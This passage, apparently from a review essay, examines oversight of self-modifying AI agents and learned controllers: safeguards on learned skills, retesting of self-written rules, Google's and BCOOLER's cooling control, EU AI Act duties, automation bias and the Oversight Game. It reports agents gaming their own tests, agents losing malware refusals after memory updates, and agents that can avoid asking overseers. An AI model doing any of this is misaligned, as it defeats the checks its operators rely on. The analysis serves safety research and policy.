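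The old version is also a better starting point for repairs. The researchers took 42 failed programs and had language models edit either the failed code or the old version. After six rounds, 14 programs were still unsafe when the models edited the failed code, compared with one when they edited the old version. These were small tasks with a correct old version and reliable tests, and a cloud operator may have neither.

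Restoring an agent's settings does not undo what it has already done to the outside world, as *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) acknowledges. In a group, the operator also has to find every agent that copied a bad lesson, or the restored agent may learn it again from one of them. Finding them requires a record of where each lesson came from, which the safeguard in *Practice Makes Unsafe* keeps for every skill.

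That safeguard checks skills when an agent saves them and again when it reuses them. It cut harm in later tasks from 21.3 to 4.0 percent, but the share of useful work completed fell from 53.3 to 40.7 percent. A version that tried to preserve the useful parts of each skill held harm to 5.3 percent and completed 52.0 percent of the useful work.

### Retesting after every change

In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote new rules for themselves after a failure. Where possible, software outside the agent then used the new rule to rerun up to three cases the agent had failed and two it had handled well. It kept the rule only if it helped with a failure and made nothing noticeably worse. Of the 383 rules it rejected after such reruns, 211 had fixed the original problem but damaged something that used to work,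 so an operator who checked only the original problem would have accepted those 211.

Although each rule had passed a test on its own, the rules were not necessarily safe together. In one run, the number of active rules grew from 13 to 70, and the agent went from performing slightly better than an unchanged copy to slightly worse. The researchers also tested the whole set of rules, but that test reran only recorded failures and missed a small decline spread over many tasks. These tests measured task performance, so an operator would need to add separate safety tests.

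Frequent retesting also gives harmful changes more chances to pass. If a test misses 5 percent of harmful changes and an agent proposes 100 of them, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99 percent. Retesting is expensive and slow as well. Tayebati and colleagues' system cost 72 percent more than the ordinary agent and took 1.7 to 7 times as long.

### Limiting what can change, and how fast

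An agent that can edit its own tests can pass them by making them easier. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that reported gains may then reflect changed tests instead of better behaviour. *RegenHarness* (2026), a system for controlling robots, lets the updating software change components such as task templates and recovery procedures, but not its own acceptance test or the robot's safety interlocks. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends the same separation but notes that it has not yet been tested over several generations of a self-revising robot.

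This is probably the easiest bound to apply, and like a gateway's rules it does not depend on the agent's cooperation. It protects the tests but does not improve them. SE-Agent refused far fewer requests for malware after adding to its memory, although it had not changed any test. Locking the memory against all changes would make it of little use to the agent.

An operator can also slow the spread of changes across a group. Suppose 1,000 agents each do ten tasks a day, and a new lesson causes harm once in 500 tasks. If all of them adopt it at once, they cause about 140 harmful actions in the first week. If ten agents try it for a week first, they cause one or two. The trial has about a 75 percent chance of producing at least one harmful action for the operator to notice, so about a quarter of such trials would produce none.

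None of these studies tested a gradual rollout of learned changes in a group, although Microsoft expanded SelfTune this way. Mao and colleagues' results suggest that the delay must come when changes pass from one agent to another, since slowing each agent's own learning might achieve little. In two of their set-ups, three malicious tasks raised the average rate of later harm from 16.0 to 35.3 percent, and six more raised it only to 41.3 percent. The trial agents would also need a separate memory, or what they learned would reach the other 990 agents before the week ended.

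## Human oversight of a cooling plant and under European law

Releasing a learned change slowly helps only if somebody is watching and can still stop it. Operators at Google's data centres have supervised a learned cooling controller in this way. Their job was easier than most because the controller acted only once every five minutes and was the only learner running the plant.

### From advice to control

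Google started with a program that gave advice. In 2016, Evans and Gao, in *DeepMind AI reduces energy used for cooling Google data centers by 40%*, announced large savings from a system whose recommendations staff checked and carried out themselves. The operators found that this took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could have the savings without the manual work. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe the replacement, which changes the plant's settings directly:

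1. Every five minutes, a cloud service collects readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The service discards actions that it has little confidence in or that would break the operators' safety limits. It then picks the action with the lowest predicted energy use.
4. A local control system at the data centre checks the choice against its own limits before carrying it out.

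The local check still protects the plant if the cloud service makes a mistake. If the controller breaks a limit anyway, the plant switches automatically to a neutral state, and the software smooths the change. Operators can also end AI control at any time, which returns the plant to its ordinary rules.

Google gave up some savings for safety by confining the controller to a narrower range of settings than it might have used. Energy use per unit of cooling was 12 percent below its historical level at launch and around 30 percent below it nine months later. This comparison with the past cannot separate the controller's effect from that of other changes at the sites.

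### Two buildings and 83 limits

A later trial provides better evidence. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, tested a controller called BCOOLER on a university campus and in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. It chose up to twelve settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps running. It had to stay within 59 limits on its actions and 24 on their results.

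Software can guarantee a limit on an action by never proposing a setting outside it. A limit on a result, such as the temperature of the water leaving the plant, depends on a prediction. BCOOLER uses ten neural networks and permits an action only if

μ + σ ≤ u

where μ is their average prediction, σ measures how much they disagree, and u is the limit. Suppose the water must stay at or below 45°F (about 7°C). An action with a predicted result of 44.5 passes if σ is 0.3 but fails if σ is 0.8. This makes the controller cautious in unfamiliar situations, but it offers little protection if all ten networks have learned from the same faulty sensor.

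BCOOLER compares up to 100,000 combinations of settings and usually picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use, allowing for uncertainty. In 5 percent of decisions, it tries a promising combination whose prediction is less certain. It retrains every day, so its policy changed throughout the trial.

The building's ordinary rules ran the plant until an operator flipped a switch to let BCOOLER take over. Control returned to the rules automatically if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or failed to produce an action. The researchers and Trane, the company that supplied the building management system, could also each stop it manually. After a manual stop, Trane had to flip the switch again before BCOOLER could resume. SOL, by contrast, lets a failing model regain control without human approval.

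BCOOLER used 9 percent less energy than Trane's rules at one site and 13 percent less at the other, even though engineers had tuned the rules beforehand. Luo and colleagues alternated the two controllers daily for three months and compared hours with similar weather and demand. BCOOLER saved least when the weather was hot and demand was high, perhaps because equipment running near full capacity leaves few options. It stayed within its limits on results about as often as Trane's rules did.

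### What the operators had to notice

Five minutes is long enough for a person to read a screen and intervene. SmartHarvest, which predicts how many processor cores a customer will need every 25 milliseconds, makes 12,000 predictions in that time. But many of BCOOLER's problems took much longer than five minutes to find:

- Early models ignored the settings they were supposed to choose. The ordinary rules had rarely varied those settings, so the networks could predict energy use from other measurements alone. The usual accuracy score looked good. The researchers found the fault by changing one setting at a time and checking whether the prediction changed as an engineer would expect.
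- Some limits contradicted each other and left no permitted action.
- Other limits were stricter than necessary, which the team discovered by comparing BCOOLER's choices with what the ordinary rules did.
- Sensors failed, stuck at one value or drifted. Automatic checks caught many of these faults, but others came to light only when someone watched closely or BCOOLER lost control.

Even an attentive operator could misread a good decision. BCOOLER learned that it could set a chiller to 47°F when the water limit was 45°F, because the chiller's sensor read two degrees too high and the water came out at 45°F. An operator who saw only the setting might have overridden it. If a technician later recalibrated the sensor, the same setting would produce water at 47°F until BCOOLER adapted or lost control.

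Luo and colleagues do not report how often people or software ended AI control, or how quickly staff reacted. Their trials show that the arrangement can work when experts from DeepMind, Google and Trane pay close attention, but an ordinary building would have fewer people watching for problems.

### The record up to 2026

Rawat does not count Google's data-centre controller as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it might be predictive control, which plans from a model's forecasts. Luo and colleagues, many of them from DeepMind and Google, weaken this doubt by describing BCOOLER's core algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres. The distinction between the two methods is also small, since BCOOLER predicts 15 minutes ahead and searches for the best action.

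There is now some evidence from elsewhere. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites a 2025 report by Zhan and colleagues that a policy learned from recorded data achieved savings of 14 to 21 percent in a production data centre. It also cites criticism that outsiders could not reproduce Google's original figure of 40 percent. The Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that published savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator would achieve. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* adds that learned controllers have performed worse in the field when conditions changed.

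Newer products may be harder to supervise. In October 2026, Honeywell introduced Forge Cognition, a platform whose AI agents coordinate actions across a building's systems. Climate Control News' *AI platform for facility operations* (2026) reports a pilot of the platform at Nvidia's Voyager campus. Google's and Luo's results come from plants with one controller each, so they are weak evidence of how well operators could supervise several at once.

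### When European law counts a system as high-risk

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its main safety duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the uses that can put a system in this class, including use as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, such as cloud services and data centres.

Running in a data centre does not by itself make software high-risk. The Act's original text defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure could endanger people or property. Recital 55, which explains the infrastructure rule, describes components that directly protect people or the infrastructure but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. One of its examples is a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre.

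A learned cooling controller does not fit this description well. Its purpose is to save energy, and a data centre cannot run without something controlling its cooling, so the recital suggests that the controller is not a safety component. On the other hand, overheating can damage servers, which are property. Google's local check looks much more like a safety component, but if it consists entirely of rules that people wrote, it probably does not count as AI under the Act. The high-risk rules might therefore cover neither part. They are even less likely to cover an autoscaler that only trades cost against response time.

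A provider, the organisation that develops a system or has it developed, may conclude that its system is not high-risk despite being on the list. It must document that assessment before putting the system into service and must register the system, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. Amendments in 2026 removed AI built into machinery from the direct scope of the high-risk rules, so a learned controller sold inside a chiller may instead have to meet requirements under the separate Machinery Regulation.

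### What the law expects of the overseer

The provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the text of the Act's rule on human oversight, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
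- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system so that it halts "in a safe state"

These duties apply only as far as is appropriate and proportionate, and systems with greater risk and autonomy must have stronger measures. The provider may build the measures into the system or specify what the deployer, the organisation using it, should do. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that oversight is meant to address risks that remain after the Act's other safeguards, such as risk management and record keeping, have been applied.

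The safe-state requirement matters especially for cooling, because servers keep producing heat when a controller stops. A suitable stop button would return the plant to control by its ordinary rules, much as SOL's clean-up function restores a server's normal settings. BCOOLER's switch appears to meet this requirement. Someone who did not know why the chiller was set to 47 would have found it harder to interpret BCOOLER's output correctly.

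Article 14 sets no time limit for a person to notice a fault or react, so the provider has to work one out for each system. A controller that acts every 25 milliseconds needs an automatic safeguard.

### A policy that changes after approval

A learning system can also corrupt its own training data. Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must reduce as far as possible the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for ...". SmartHarvest had this problem when a customer used all the cores it had left them, and its safeguard discarded those readings so that the system would not learn from them.

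The same article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to keep a system robust. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) finds legal shortcomings in these provisions. The *Robustness guideline* from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, is more practical and includes a chapter on how continually learning systems degrade and what providers can do about it.

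The Act also has to distinguish ordinary learning from changes that need a new check. Before a high-risk system enters service, its provider must ensure that it is assessed against the Act's requirements. For critical infrastructure, the provider can do the assessment itself. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Article 3 defines such a modification as a change that was not foreseen in the first assessment and that affects compliance, or one that alters the system's intended purpose.

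Under Article 43, learning does not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined the changes to the system and its performance in advance and included them in the technical documentation. Suppose BCOOLER were a high-risk system:

| What changes | Likely result |
|---|---|
| It retrains each night, within the range of behaviour and performance that the provider documented | No new assessment |
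| Staff relax a safety limit that the documents treated as fixed, which affects compliance | New assessment |
| The owner also uses it to control smoke extraction during fires | New assessment, because its purpose has changed |
| A neighbouring agent learns to shift heavy computing work to the afternoon | No new assessment, because BCOOLER has not changed |

The last case is a problem for shared systems because a change in the neighbour's behaviour could make the original assessment unreliable without anyone modifying BCOOLER. Other parts of the Act partly cover this case. Article 15 requires resilience to faults that arise when a system interacts with others, and Article 72 requires providers to keep monitoring their systems in use, including interactions with other AI systems where relevant. But a provider may be unable to tell why the neighbour's behaviour changed.

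The strictness of the exemption also depends on what the provider documents. One provider might list the allowed range for each setting, while another might describe little more than the training method. A vague description allows more learning without a new assessment, but makes the first assessment less informative. The Act requires a detailed description and the technical measures that will keep the system compliant, so describing only the training method should not be enough.

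### When the rules apply

None of these high-risk duties applies yet in December 2026. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, postponed them. Lewis Silkin reports that they will now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including critical digital infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. *Article 113* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the same date for the Annex III rules.

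Article 111 generally exempts high-risk systems already in service when the rules begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A learning system put into service in November 2027 could have a very different policy a year later under the same design, so the exemption might cover behaviour that nobody had seen when the rules took effect. Lewis Silkin advises organisations to use the delay to prepare, because the requirements remain and take a long time to meet.

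### Aircraft and trading floors

Aviation regulators have been more cautious about systems that keep learning. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. Its European counterpart, EASA, limited the guidance in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning to models that developers freeze before approval. Freezing models suits an aircraft, where one approval process covers all the equipment on board, better than a cloud platform where neighbouring agents keep learning.

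European financial rules take almost the opposite approach, allowing fast algorithms but requiring the firms that run them to have an emergency stop. Under Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, a trading firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, on every venue where it trades. It must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, and its monitoring must raise alerts within five seconds. Exchanges and other venues must also be able to cancel a member's orders in some circumstances.

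A software failure at the American trading firm Knight Capital in August 2012 shows why it helps to be able to stop a system before diagnosing the fault. The firm lost more than $460 million after its software sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order, staff had failed to install new code on one of eight servers. While trying to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which spread the fault to those servers.

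Cancelling all outstanding orders does not undo trades that have already gone through. Similarly, stopping every agent on a cloud platform would not relieve overloaded machines, so the operator would also need a fallback that could reduce the load.

### Whether a person can keep up

Experiments on automation bias give little reason to expect that a person will catch a rare mistake. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor a simulated flight, some with an automated aid and some without. Students with the aid missed about 40 percent of the events it failed to point out, while students without it missed about 3 percent. Many students with the aid also followed its wrong advice when reliable instruments contradicted it.

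People watch an automated system less closely when it has a good record. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) asked volunteers to monitor an automated system while doing two other tasks. The volunteers caught about 33 percent of its failures when its reliability was constant and 82 percent when its reliability varied. They did much better when monitoring was their only task. The volunteers were not professionals, but cloud operators also have other work to do, and they have good reason to relax when a controller has run well for months.

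Human reaction time is another obstacle to oversight. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control when there was no emergency. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. An agent acting every 25 milliseconds would make 76 decisions in the shorter time and more than 1,000 in the longer one. An alert told the drivers when to act, whereas an operator may first have to work out that something is wrong.

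Adding agents can overload the person supervising them even if each agent rarely needs help. Suppose each of 20 agents needs a decision from the same person every ten minutes, and each decision takes 30 seconds. That person is busy all the time, and any extra request starts a queue. People who approved every action of cloud agents also began to miss things.

The Act deals with automation bias by requiring providers to make overseers aware of it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, describes how responsibility for reducing the bias is divided unevenly between providers and deployers. That division matters because the deployer usually decides how many systems each person must watch and what other work that person has, and knowing about the bias does not give them more time to check.

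A person can still oversee fast learners by supervising something that changes more slowly than their individual actions. Google's operators set the boundaries, watched the plant's condition and could switch it back to ordinary rules. This works if software enforces the boundaries between the operator's checks and the operator has a good measure of the whole system's health. It works badly for pricing algorithms, because nobody knows what price a competitive market would produce.

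### An agent that learns when to ask

An agent could also reduce the workload by asking for help only when it needs it. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this as a game between an agent and a human overseer. At each step, the agent chooses to act alone ("play") or ask, and the human simultaneously chooses to trust or oversee it. The human can correct the action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and the human has chosen to oversee.

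In the simplest version, both players receive the same reward. An unsafe action reduces that reward by 50, while asking and overseeing each reduce it by 0.1. If overseeing prevents the harm, asking is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 0.2/50, or 0.4 percent.

The main guarantee is that if the agent gains by acting alone instead of asking, the human does not lose. It requires the game to be a Markov potential game. In such a game, a single function Φ, the potential, rises or falls by exactly as much as any player's expected total reward does when that player alone changes policy. The two totals can then be written as

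agent's total = Φ + U_A
human's total = Φ + U_H

where U_A does not depend on the agent's own policy and U_H does not depend on the human's. If the agent stops asking in some state and gains 3, U_A has not changed, so Φ must have risen by 3. The human therefore gains at least 3, provided U_H has not fallen.

Overman and Bayati have to assume this last condition, which they call the ask-burden assumption. It means that, apart from the effect on Φ, the human never benefits from being asked more often. The experiments on complacency give some reason to doubt this, because an overseer who gets few questions may become worse at noticing faults. Giving both players identical rewards satisfies the condition, but the shared reward must then cover everything the human cares about, including staying alert.

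Small differences between the players' rewards can weaken the guarantee considerably. If each player's reward may differ from a shared reward by up to κ at every step, the human can lose as much as 4κ/(1 − γ) when the agent gains by acting alone. With γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.1, this loss can reach 40, nearly as much as the penalty for an unsafe action.

Many conflicts between agents are not potential games. In matching pennies, one player gains by switching to match, then the other gains by switching to differ. After four such switches they are back where they started. A potential would have to rise with each switch and still return to its starting value, so none can exist. Some games in which agents compete for shared resources do have a potential, but an operator cannot assume that a particular group of autoscalers has one.

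Overman and Bayati first tested the idea on a grid where lava had appeared after the agent's training. The human knew which moves were immediately dangerous but not how to reach the goal, and corrected the agent by picking a safe move at random. The share of unsafe moves fell from about 15 percent to zero within 2,500 rounds of training. By the end, the agent still asked and the human still oversaw in 28.2 percent of steps.

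In a second test, language models handled office and household tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. After training, the agent asked the human in 99.4 percent of risky situations and 3.9 percent of safe ones. A second language model played the human, so the test could not measure fatigue or slow reactions. Even a rate of 3.9 percent would be too high for a fast agent. If it made one decision a second, all in safe situations, it would ask about 140 unnecessary questions an hour.

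The agent's underlying policy was frozen in both tests, as the theorem also assumes. The agent learned only whether to ask, so the results do not cover an agent whose other behaviour keeps changing. The design also cannot meet Article 14 by itself, because the human cannot stop an agent that chooses not to ask. An operator would have to add a separate stop button.

### Duties when the learners have different owners

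Most of these rules assign each system to an organisation that can test it, watch it and switch it off. Some of them still work when several organisations run learners on the same platform:

| Duty | With several owners |
|---|---|
| Stop one's own agents (trading rules, Article 14) | Works, although the neighbours must cope with the sudden change |
| Record which algorithm took each action (trading rules) | Works, and helps investigators trace a failure across owners |
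| Let the shared venue cancel a member's orders (trading rules) | Works, because the venue can act on any member |
| Monitor interactions with other AI systems (Article 72) | Needs data that other owners may keep private |
| Prevent feedback loops (Article 15) | Works for loops the provider can observe, but may miss those that pass through another owner's agent |
| Describe learned changes in advance (Article 43) | Leaves out what other owners' agents will learn |
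| Understand and override the system (Article 14) | Gives the overseer no authority over the other agents |
| Freeze the policy before approval (aviation guidance) | Keeps conditions stable only if every owner does it |

The trading rules are the best starting point for a shared cloud. Each customer could stop its own agents, and the cloud provider could stop anyone's, as an exchange can. The provider would need a measure of the platform's condition and a tested fallback for every service it might interrupt, but it would not need to understand each policy. Giving one company this power is also risky, because a mistaken stop could halt many customers at once. Competing petrol stations have no equivalent of an exchange, so even if each company had a stop button, nobody could stop them all.
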